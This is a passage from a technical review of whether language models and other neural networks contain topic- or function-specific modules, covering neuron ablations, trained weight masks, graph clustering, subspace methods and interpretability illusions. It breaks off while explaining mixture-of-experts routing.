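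The researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 to list the skills required by questions from 174 multiple-choice datasets. For each dataset, they then pruned the model and recorded how much of each weight matrix remained. They combined the two to score how strongly each matrix was linked to each skill. The matrices formed groups with different mixtures of skills, but when skills were grouped by the matrices they relied on, the groups did not match categories such as memory, language or social cognition.

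The researchers also trained only the matrices associated with the skills in a dataset. These matrices changed more than randomly chosen ones, but training them did not clearly give better accuracy than training the random ones, and training all the matrices worked best. One sentence in the discussion calls the skills more rigidly localised, which contradicts these results.

The study does not strongly contradict the evidence for separate neurons. Han and colleagues found the neurons for all four domains mainly in the same middle and late layers, so a matrix can serve every domain while separate neurons within it specialise. The links between skills and matrices are also indirect. If most questions that require reasoning also require working memory, the method cannot show which of the two skills a matrix supports.

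### Reasoning domains and academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons dedicated to academic subjects, although removing neurons with a slight preference for a subject selectively harmed performance. Models can lack dedicated subject neurons for several reasons, even if they have partly separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning.

Attribution patching compares prompts on the same topic, so it would miss a neuron that is equally active throughout biology texts. The results of Han and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about whether such neurons exist, though they do show specialisation in the steps that lead to an answer.

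Academic subjects may also be the wrong categories for finding specialised neurons. Biology and physics exams can both require recalling a fact, calculating a ratio or predicting how a system will behave. If models organise their neurons by kind of processing, each subject will draw on several groups. The code-selective neurons that mattered for mathematical word problems fit this explanation, as do the neurons that arithmetic and code shared in the larger models. But no one has tested the explanation by applying the same method to both academic subjects and kinds of reasoning.

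The word "language" refers to different things in the two studies. The neurons for correct English also appeared in early layers, where they may help the model parse its input, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found language-selective neurons mainly in the final layers.

Choosing neurons by their effect instead of their average activation probably matters too, as it did when Le and Li compared CRANE with LAPE. But they compared the methods on languages, not academic subjects.

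The difference in damage also depends on how many neurons are ablated, though the direct test of this covers only reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating 0.1% of the neurons did nine times as much damage within a domain as outside it. The ratio fell to 4.7 with 1% of the neurons and to 2.6 with 5%. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2%, and removing the neurons for an academic subject did at least twice as much damage to that subject as to the others. The two results are therefore closer than they first appear, although the studies used different tests and replaced activations differently.

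There is little evidence that larger models specialise more. The six models in the new study were all at least three times as large as the largest that Armstrong and colleagues used, but specialisation did not increase steadily with size among them: the ratio of damage within domains to damage across them was 12.3 in a model with 32 billion parameters, 6.4 in one with 70 billion and 8.5 in one with 123 billion. Running the same 46 tasks on models with one to seven billion parameters would fill the gap between these models and GPT-2.

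A better experiment would vary the subject and the kind of reasoning separately. Researchers could write arithmetic problems about cells and about court fines, and questions about people's feelings in a biology laboratory and in a courtroom. If the two sets of arithmetic problems shared more neurons than the two sets about biology, the model would be organised more by reasoning than by subject.

The experiment would also need pairs of prompts that differ in a fact about the subject. One pair could cover which organ pumps blood and which filters it, and another who brings a lawsuit and who defends against it. If neurons found using some biology facts also mattered for other biology facts, but not for legal ones, the model would have something close to a biology module that average activations had not revealed.

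## Finding modules in the weights

Two functions can share a neuron but rely on different weights, so some researchers look for modules among weights instead of neurons. One approach trains a mask that removes every weight a chosen function doesn't need. Another treats the network as a graph and looks for groups of strongly connected neurons. Masks have produced more useful evidence because each mask is trained for a known function, whereas a strongly connected group may have no recognisable function.

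### Training a mask

Csordás and colleagues train a mask in five steps:

1. Freeze the trained network and give every weight a score, l. The score sets the probability of keeping the weight, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−l)), which starts at 0.9.
2. Keep or remove each weight at random according to its p, then run the remaining network on examples of one function, such as addition.
3. Calculate how each score should change to reduce the network's error, and adjust it slightly.
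4. Lower every score a little as a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Repeat many times, then keep the weights whose p is above 0.5.

If addition doesn't depend on a weight, only the penalty affects its score, which keeps falling until the mask removes the weight. If addition does depend on it, the error pushes the score back up.

Gradient descent needs a slope, but a switch jumps between 0 and 1. The method gets around this by calculating a smooth value as well:

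s = σ(l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The network keeps the weight if s is above 0.5, but the gradient calculation treats the switch as if it had the value s. For example, a weight with p = 0.9 has a score of about 2.2. If the random term is 1.2, s is 0.73 and the weight stays. If the random term is 3.2, s is 0.27 and the weight goes. In both cases s has a slope, so the score can change.

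The final switches have to be fully on or off because a mask that could multiply each weight by any number might change the network's function. If the penalty is too weak, unneeded weights stay in the mask and make two functions appear to share more weights than they do, while too strong a penalty removes weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues set the penalty by training a mask on the network's whole task, increasing the penalty until performance starts to drop, and then reducing it slightly.

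### Specialisation and reuse

They tested whether networks use different weights for different functions (specialisation) and the same weights for a function they perform more than once (reuse).

To test specialisation, they trained small networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between. When a feed-forward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other. A recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

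Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if every addition weight also served multiplication, the shared weights would be only 26% of all the weights in either mask. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 100% in that case.

To test reuse, they trained networks to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. One set of weights could in principle calculate both sums. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

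| Weights kept | Feed-forward, a + b | Feed-forward, c + d | Recurrent, a + b | Recurrent, c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except that mask | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |
| Mask for c + d | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| All except that mask | 92 | 21 | 99 | 2 |

The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, which is a clear double dissociation between two copies of the same function. Similarly, a language model with separate weights for biology and law might still process the two subjects the same way.

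The masks could have missed shared weights, so the researchers made a network that had to share them between the two sums. They copied the input and output weights of one sum to the other, so the hidden layers received identical signals for both. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two operations share weights depends more on where their signals enter and leave a network than on how similar the operations are. This could help explain why languages, which have fewer tokens in common, separate more easily than academic subjects in language models. But the networks they tested on arithmetic were tiny and not transformers.

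How much tasks share weights also depends on the network's spare capacity. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were shuffled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, yet the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights until the network began to run out of free ones. A large language model has many weights but also a lot to learn, so it is hard to say whether it has weights to spare.

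Csordás and colleagues tested a small transformer on SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that the network has to translate into sequences of moves. They first trained it on the full range of commands, then trained masks to select the weights needed for restricted sets. In one set, "jump" appeared only by itself, while other verbs appeared in combinations. The selected weights often failed on the combinations left out. The researchers take this as evidence that the transformer had learned patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. However, the penalty used to train the masks favours keeping as few weights as possible, so a mask might remove a general rule if a smaller set of weights can handle the restricted commands.

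The experiment most like a search for topics used networks that sort photographs into ten classes. The researchers trained a mask on nine of the classes to remove the weights that only the tenth needed. Accuracy fell sharply on the tenth class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, a network tended to label aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

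### Whether the search creates the module

The main objection to these results is that a mask search may assemble a subnetwork that the full network never uses. Even 1,000 weights allow about 10³⁰¹ masks, and some of them may perform a function by chance.

For example, suppose a neuron receives the number a through one connection with a weight of 1, and the number b through two connections with weights of 1 and −1. The contributions from b cancel, so the neuron outputs a. If a mask removes the −1 connection, the neuron outputs a + b, so a search for a subnetwork that adds would find one even though the full network cannot add.

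Csordás and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite a 2019 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues got useful performance from networks with random weights by training only a mask. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses masks as a way of training, and tries to improve an already fine-tuned language model by learning which weights to remove.

The inverted masks are a good response to this objection. If the full network never used the subnetwork for a + b, removing it should not reduce accuracy on a + b. But in the feed-forward network, accuracy fell from 100% to 20%.

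Csordás and colleagues also applied a mask to only half of a network's layers. If the mask had created a new way of performing the function, the masked layers would probably produce outputs that the unmasked layers could not use. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. It fell more only when they masked the early layers of a large feed-forward network trained on the two sums. A smaller version did not have this problem. The researchers suggest that the large network had several redundant pathways, and that the mask had cut some of them in half.

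Repeating the search gave similar masks. In networks trained on photographs, two masks for the same pair of classes overlapped by 93% on average. This makes it less likely that the search picks one of many equally good subnetworks, but it could still construct the same artificial subnetwork twice. Training masks on an untrained copy of the network would be another useful control. If those masks were as small and accurate as the originals, finding a mask would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

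### Language-specialised subnetworks

In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) looked for modules in XLM-R, an older multilingual transformer, using masks that switch off whole attention heads instead of single weights. For each language, they estimated how sensitive the model's error was to each head, removed the least important 10% of heads, and repeated this until performance fell to 95% of its original level. The remaining heads formed the subnetwork for that language.

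They measured specialisation by asking which training examples had most influenced an answer. For a training example z and a test example t, the influence is

I(z, t) = Σ_e cos(g_e(z), g_e(t))

where g_e(z) is the gradient of the model's error on z after training round e. If the gradients for z and t point in similar directions, adjusting the weights to reduce the error on z would also reduce the error on t. The model had trained on 2,000 examples in each of five languages. For every test example, the researchers took the 100 training examples with the highest influence and counted how many were in the same language. About 20 would be expected if language made no difference.

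The researchers did this for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and deciding whether a product review is positive. Using a language's own subnetwork instead of the full model increased that language's share of the influential examples in most cases, by one to eight percentage points. For German reviews, the German share rose from 33% to 35%, but the English share rose more, from 17% to 24%. In the first task, the German and Russian subnetworks shared all their heads with the English one.

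For German paraphrases, the researchers compared the German subnetwork with random subnetworks of the same size. None of the random ones increased the influence of German examples, which suggests that removing heads alone does not make a model more specialised.

They also processed German text with the English and Korean subnetworks. This raised the share of Korean examples among the training examples that worked most strongly against the correct answer by 10 and 8 percentage points, respectively, whereas random subnetworks tended to lower it. The identified subnetworks therefore behave differently from random ones. But showing that the German subnetwork is specific to German would also require evidence that the English and Korean subnetworks increase the influence of German examples less than the German subnetwork does, and the reported contrast concerns Korean examples.

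Training can make even a random subnetwork highly specialised. When Choenni and colleagues assigned random heads to each language and trained only those heads on that language's examples, 97% of the most influential examples for the English subnetwork were in English. But average accuracy on paraphrases was only about 56%, compared with 78% for the subnetworks chosen by importance. A high specialisation score can therefore result from the training method and may not mean that the network works well.

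### Masks for facts and skills

More recent work applies masks to larger language models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tests whether a model uses the same components for a fact however someone asks about it. The researchers trained masks over neurons and attention heads in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each mask was for one fact in one format, such as the official language of a country in a multiple-choice question.

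Their search minimises

L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + 10 L_spar

The first term rewards selecting parts that, when set to zero, stop the model from giving the answer. The second rewards selecting parts that can restore the answer when a placeholder such as "xx" replaces the country's name. The third penalises effects on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. The fourth penalises the number of parts selected.

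For facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected parts lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format fell by at most 8%. Restoring only the selected parts recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. These tests used new wordings of the questions, so the masks had not merely adapted to particular sentences.

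This test is stricter than those in most ablation studies because it covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity together. However, the search optimises for all three, so some of the separation may reflect its ability to find unusual combinations of parts. One could check this by training masks for two trivially different formats, such as questions with and without a question mark. If those masks also passed the tests, the separation between ordinary formats would be less meaningful.

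Evidence that does not depend on masks also supports the conclusion. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through training and looked at 1,031 cases where it already knew a fact in one format and was competent in a second format. In 48% of them, it did not yet know the fact in the second format.

The results do not rule out a module for geography. The specificity term penalises any neuron that many geographical facts depend on, so the search would tend to leave out the neurons such a module would contain. To look for one, researchers could train one mask on many facts about geography in several formats and penalise damage to the model's knowledge of other subjects.

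*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes a less demanding search of GPT-2 and Pythia models, for weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone when all other weights are set to zero. These weights only have to be sufficient for the predictions, so the full model might be able to make the same predictions without them. The study also concerns a processing step rather than a topic.

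Some studies select subnetworks without training a mask. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) builds masks for different personas from activation statistics. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the weights with the largest gradients for each of six categories of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals. Its prompts ask the model to identify a question's category, so the selected weights may matter more for recognising that a question requires analysis than for doing the analysis. The method also takes a fixed percentage of the weights, so it produces a subnetwork for every category whether or not the model has one.

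### The network as a graph

Researchers can also look for modules without choosing a function first. They treat each neuron as a point and each weight as a connection, then look for groups of neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network.

A standard measure is the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ_k (strength of connections leaving group k / total connection strength of group k's members)

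The strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight, and a low n-cut means that the groups are well separated. Suppose that input neurons A and B connect to output neurons C and D with these weights:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 3 |

If A is grouped with C, and B with D, connections with a total strength of 2 leave each group. Every neuron has a total connection strength of 4, so each group's total is 8. The n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping A with D and B with C would give 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5. If all four weights were equal, either grouping would give 1.

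A real network has too many possible groupings to try every one, so researchers use an approximate method called spectral clustering. They then compare the result with a null baseline. Early studies found that trained networks are typically easier to divide into groups than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

Strong connections within a group do not show that the group has its own function. Casper et al. (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured connections and function separately. They report that image-classification networks are often both highly clusterable and specialised.

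### Why graphs suit transformers poorly

The strength of an attention head's connections depends on the hidden states, so the same two positions may be strongly connected in one text and barely connected in another. A graph of the weights shows how the head calculates its connections but not which ones it will make.

The residual stream creates a more serious problem, because it connects almost any component to all the later ones. Its coordinates are also largely arbitrary. Suppose one neuron reads only the first coordinate and another reads only the second, each with a weight of 1. The graph then separates into two groups. If we rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to compensate, each neuron reads both coordinates with weights of about 0.71 in absolute value. The neurons' activations stay the same, but the graph no longer separates into groups.

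Weights also do not show whether signals reinforce or cancel each other. If one neuron carries a code signal plus a prose signal, and another carries the prose signal minus the code signal, a third neuron that adds them receives only the prose signal. The graph would show two strong positive connections from neurons that respond to code, although no information about code reaches the third neuron.

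### Clusters in ordinarily trained networks

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested how well the weights of ordinary networks separate into clusters. They measure clusterability as

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

For the four-neuron example, C is (9 + 9) / (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = 0.9. With k clusters of equal size and no structure in the weights, C should be about 1/k.

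In a network trained to classify photographs, two clusters gave a C of only about 0.6. The table shows the results for Pythia-70m, a small language model, before any training to make it modular.

| Number of clusters | Clusterability | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Only the division into two clusters is clearly above chance, and even that may not reflect real structure, because the baseline of 1/k assumes clusters of equal size. If one cluster contained 72% of the inputs and outputs and the other 28%, weights with no structure would give 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.60. Shuffling the weights while keeping the cluster sizes fixed would be a better baseline.

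The low scores do not prove that the model has no modules, because the clustering method does not directly maximise C. Three of the five divisions the method produced scored slightly worse than chance. Rotating the residual stream could also change these scores without changing what the model does.

Golechha and colleagues then switched off one cluster at a time, or all but one, to test whether clusters specialise. In ordinary image networks, different clusters mattered for different classes. In a small Gemma model answering chemistry questions, they found hardly any specialisation by question category. But they had chosen the clusters in the ordinary language models arbitrarily. The numbering of neurons is also arbitrary, so these clusters are close to random groups, and specialised neurons could be spread across all of them.

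Their results for GPT-2 are hard to interpret. The main text says that three or four clusters in the ordinary model could each make many of the predictions alone, but an appendix says the same measurements show that many predictions needed at least two clusters together. The researchers suggest that specialisation may exist at a different scale from the one they tested.

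## Looking for separate subspaces instead of separate neurons

Rotating the residual stream can hide groups in a graph of the weights without changing what the model computes. A rotation can also separate two functions that every neuron mixes together. Saha and colleagues use this idea to argue that a network can be modular even if none of its neurons specialise. They have good evidence for this in small recurrent networks, but in transformers they show only that different kinds of information can be read from different subspaces.

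### Turning the axes

Adding and subtracting the activations of two neurons recovered the code and prose signals that they mixed. Geometrically, this is a rotation. We can plot each sentence as a point, with one neuron's activation on each axis. If grammar moves the point along the rising diagonal and meaning moves it along the falling one, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each signal its own axis, so we can erase one signal and keep the other.

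Rotation works here because the two diagonals are at right angles. Suppose instead that grammar moves the dot horizontally and meaning moves it along the rising diagonal. A rotation can't line up both directions with the axes, because it preserves the 45-degree angle between them, but a transformation that also stretches or slants the paper can. Here the first neuron's activation is g + m and the second's is m, where g is the grammar signal and m is the meaning signal, so subtracting the second from the first leaves g.

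Saha and colleagues turn these cases into three levels of modularity. At each level, they look for a matrix Q that rewrites a network's internal vector h in new coordinates and splits it into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

Here z_A should serve function A, z_B should serve function B, and the residual z_res holds everything else. At the strictest level, Q is a permutation, which only reorders the existing units, so each function must have its own units. At the next level, Q is orthogonal, which also allows rotations. At the loosest level, Q can be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number. The condition number is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any direction divided by the smallest, and it is 1 for an orthogonal matrix. Each level includes every matrix allowed at the stricter levels, so a looser level should never do worse if the search finds the best matrix.

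### Double dissociations in recurrent networks

The researchers tested the method most thoroughly on recurrent networks with 256 units, which process an input over many time steps. They trained Q so that a simple readout could perform task A from z_A and task B from z_B. They then ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every step, converted the result back to the original coordinates and measured accuracy.

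They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index:

DDI = smaller drop on a targeted task − larger drop on a spared task

with negative results counted as zero. In one set of networks, the input contained both motion and colour, and a signal told the network which to report. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8%, close to guessing, but accuracy on colour only to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The smaller targeted drop is 31.4 points and the larger drop on a spared task is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero in these networks, so only the loosest level separated the two functions.

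In a second experiment, which used networks trained on 11 tasks, Saha and colleagues compared a task that requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus with one that requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with the softplus activation function, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks. Assigning units to tasks on this basis gave an index of 0.59, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. The invertible matrix scored only 0.70, even though every rotation is also an invertible matrix, so the search does not always find the best matrix.

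Networks with the tanh activation function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1, looked far less modular. Only 30% of their units varied mainly with one task, and ablating selected units gave an index of 0.00. The index was 0.08 with a learned permutation, 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with an invertible matrix. Someone who examined only single units would therefore have missed a clear double dissociation.

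### Content and style in images

Pretrained vision and language models do not have separate tasks with known answers, so Saha and colleagues trained Q on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. For images, they redrew 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. A pair was either two versions of the same photograph, which differ only in style, or two photographs redrawn in the same style, which differ only in content.

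Training pulls the members of a pair together in the subspace for what they share. For content, it minimises the average of

L_content = −ln [e^(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(s(x, x⁻)/τ)]

where x⁺ is another version of the same photograph, x⁻ stands for each of the other images in turn, s is the similarity between two images in the content subspace, and τ controls how much the closest wrong matches count. The loss falls when x is more similar to x⁺ than to the other images. Since x and x⁺ differ in style, the content subspace has to ignore style to make them similar. A matching loss trains the style subspace.

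The test used 100 new photographs, each rendered in 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. For each image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the image's style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the same calculation with content and style swapped. A ratio of 1 means the two subspaces do equally well.

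For Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images, the style ratio was 1.1 with a permutation, 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with an invertible matrix. The content ratio rose from 1.0 to 2.6 and then 5.3. Most other vision models showed the same progression, but the ratios for the ResNets stayed between about 1.0 and 1.4 wherever the researchers report usable figures, so the method does not work on every model.

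### Syntax and semantics in language models

For language, the researchers took 3,900 pairs of paraphrases from a public collection and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sentence with the same structure as each original but different words. This gave each original one sentence that shared its meaning and another that shared its grammar.

They tested the result on 627 other sentences, each with 70 paraphrases and 70 sentences of the same structure, all written by Gemini. In the syntax test, one sentence with the right structure had to stand out from 70 paraphrases. In the semantics test, one paraphrase had to stand out from 70 sentences with the same structure. The syntax score is

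S₁ = (accuracy of the syntax subspace − accuracy of the semantics subspace) / accuracy of the syntax subspace

with both accuracies measured on the syntax test. S₂ is the corresponding score for the semantics subspace on the semantics test. The table shows both scores when only the nearest neighbour counts.

| Model | S₁, permutation | S₁, rotation | S₁, invertible | S₂, permutation | S₂, rotation | S₂, invertible |
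|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The paper's main table is captioned as Pythia 410M, but the text attributes the table's figures to GPT-2 XL. An appendix lists the same figures under Pythia 410M, so the caption is almost certainly right.

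Rotation accounts for most of the separation, especially for syntax. But the scores are relative, so a syntax score of 0.94 could come from accuracies of 96% and 6% or of 16% and 1%. Interpreting the scores therefore also requires the accuracies, which the paper plots separately.

Shared words may explain part of the result. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often have many words in common. They find the syntax result more striking, because sentences with the same structure rarely had the same token at the same position. But this measure can miss shared words, since one extra token near the start of a sentence shifts everything after it. For example, one pair of sentences describes whales breathing through blowholes and birds communicating through songs, and both sentences also contain "their" and "when". The researchers averaged each sentence's token vectors, so a subspace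 could recognise these shared words wherever they occur. Repeating the test on word counts would show how much the language models add.

### What the transformer results leave open

The three language models have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers tested them only by retrieving similar sentences. They did not remove the syntax subspace to see whether a model would make grammatical errors but keep the meaning. They acknowledge this limitation for both vision and language and suggest such tests as a next step.

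In their motion and colour experiment, an older method found one direction for motion and one for colour. Each predicted its signal well (R² of about 0.77), but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A syntax subspace could likewise contain information about grammar that the model does not use.

Style subspaces also predicted human brain activity better than content subspaces in early visual areas, while content subspaces did better in later ones. In language areas, semantic subspaces did better than syntactic ones. This supports the claim that the subspaces contain different information, but it can't show that a model uses them separately.

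The failure of permutations is weak evidence about neurons, because the "units" in the language experiments are coordinates of a vector from the second-to-last layer, averaged over a sentence, rather than feed-forward neurons. The result is therefore compatible with Han and colleagues' finding that different domains of reasoning depend on partly different feed-forward neurons. The search method may also explain some of the failure. Training uses a soft mixture of permutations, and the researchers replace it with a real permutation only afterwards, which could lose a good solution.

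Syntax and semantics also differ from topics such as biology and law. Every sentence has both grammar and meaning, so a researcher can vary one and hold the other fixed, whereas most biology texts contain no law at all. Separate subspaces for grammar and meaning could exist even if all topics shared the meaning subspace. The experiments on recurrent networks are a better guide to searching for topic subspaces, because the researchers trained each subspace to perform a task and then measured the damage from removing it.

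### Whether the transformation creates the separation

A flexible matrix trained to separate two functions might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues ran several controls for this, but only on Swin and the recurrent networks.

When they shuffled the content and style labels before training the matrix for Swin, both ratios stayed close to 1 on new images. In the motion and colour networks, the learned matrices averaged an index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices that stretched space by the same amounts and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed where two tasks share most of their computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay. The index for those tasks never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings.

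Another control tested whether the method could separate the content of an image from its category, using handwritten digits in 100 styles. This is impossible because the digit an image shows determines its category. The method failed, as expected, but it did separate content from style in the same images. The content scores reported for the two conditions are identical to four decimal places, which is unlikely for two separately trained matrices and may be a copying error.

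These controls make it unlikely that the method can separate arbitrary labels. But shuffling the labels removes both the link between labels and images and any separation between content and style. This control therefore can't distinguish a network with separate subspaces from one in which the two properties are merely easy to read. If each property shifts the vector along its own direction, and the two directions differ at all, some invertible matrix will separate them perfectly.

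The limit on the condition number is meant to prevent the most extreme cases. In two dimensions, separating directions 45 degrees apart requires a condition number of at least 2.4, and separating those one degree apart requires about 115. Saha and colleagues report that some settings for Swin produced condition numbers of around 10,000, enough in principle to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. They also found good separation at many lower values, so their results do not depend on these extremes. Rotations are more convincing evidence because they cannot stretch anything, and rotations alone raised the style ratio to 7.2.

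An untrained copy of Swin would be another useful control. Artistic style changes colour and texture, which are already present in the pixels, so even a network with random weights might preserve enough information to separate style from content.

The objection would be much stronger if the search also allowed non-linear transformations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any neural network to any algorithm. The paper reports perfect matches even in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Restricting the search to linear transformations avoids this problem, but it assumes that the network encodes information linearly.

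### What remains in the residual

The residual could contain irrelevant details, information that both functions need, or extra copies of what is in the other two subspaces. In the motion and colour networks, removing it lowered accuracy on both tasks from about 87% to 72%, which is a loss of about two-fifths of the networks' advantage over guessing. Each task therefore depended on the residual as well as on its own subspace.

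The failed attempt to separate content from category had a similar result. Training never used style labels, and the residual identified style best, with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of 19%, compared with 14% and 15% for the other two subspaces. But those two still contained much of the information about style, so splitting a vector into three blocks does not guarantee that each property ends up in only one of them.

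### Subspace illusions

Intervening on a subspace tests whether it affects the model's output, which retrieving information from it does not. But the intervention can change the output by activating a pathway that the model normally does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with activations x, 0 and x, and its output is

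y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output does not depend on the first unit, and the second is always zero, so only the third determines the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher replaces the part of the hidden vector that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) with its value for an input of 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction appears to carry the input, although it does not involve the third unit. The first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the intervention transfers part of it to the second unit, which can affect the output but normally does not.

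Ablation can produce the same illusion. For an input of 1, removing the component along (1, 1, 0) changes the hidden vector to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to zero. A researcher could easily conclude that the direction was necessary.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2. In their prompts, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which *RAVEL* (2024) describes as learning a rotation from interventions. The method swaps part of the rotated vector between two prompts and adjusts the rotation until the output changes as intended. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn the size of each subspace, which leaves a residual much like the one Saha and colleagues use.

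The search found a direction among the neurons of one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping the value along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the values of all the layer's neurons slightly increased the preference for the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

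By contrast, swapping the value along a direction in the residual stream reversed the model's preference on average, and removing the part of that direction that the relevant attention heads ignore barely weakened the effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and checking how the model produces and uses the signal.

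Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information and reject the word "illusion". They note that the correct direction in the three-unit network also fails the test. If one removes the part of the third unit's direction that the output weights ignore, swapping in the value for an input of 5 gives an output of only 1.8. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the roles of the directions in this network are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer can exchange those roles.

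Wu and colleagues also note that the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name in only about 4% of cases, and they interpret this as finding no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so shifting nearly half the preference can matter even if the prediction stays the same. In a separate experiment on facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might not work for other facts. This criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, which tested new names and sentence templates.

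When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found a strong signal in the residual stream but almost none in the feed-forward layer, so the two groups agree on more than their dispute suggests. Removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output of later weights is an imperfect test. But if a direction works even with random weights, its effect is poor evidence that the original layer learned to use it.

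*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general problem as hidden pathways, which are inactive on normal inputs but become active under an intervention. These pathways can be harmless, but they can also lead to false claims about how a network normally works.

The recurrent networks are probably less vulnerable than GPT-2's feed-forward layer, because their hidden state carries everything from one time step to the next, but replacing a subspace with its average value instead of zero would still be a useful check. To test for the double dissociation that retrieval cannot establish, researchers could do the same to the syntax and semantics subspaces of a language model's residual stream and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of equal size.

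## Transformers trained to be modular

Transformers deliberately trained to be modular can help check whether a detection method works. If a method finds no topic modules in an ordinary transformer, the model may have none, or the method may be unable to detect them. If the same method finds modules in a deliberately modular model of the same design, it can detect such modules, and the ordinary model probably lacks them in that form.

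The most useful examples are mixtures of experts (MoE), such as Switch Transformer, in which a router sends each token to one or a few of a layer's experts. Experts are natural candidates for modules because they have clear boundaries and an engineer can remove one without changing the others.

### How a router chooses experts

The router stores a list of weights r_i for each expert. It multiplies these by the token's hidden state h to get a score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

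g_i = r_i · h

p_i = e^(g_i) / Σ_j e^(g_j)

Suppose a layer has four experts and a token's hidden state is (2, 1):

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 |
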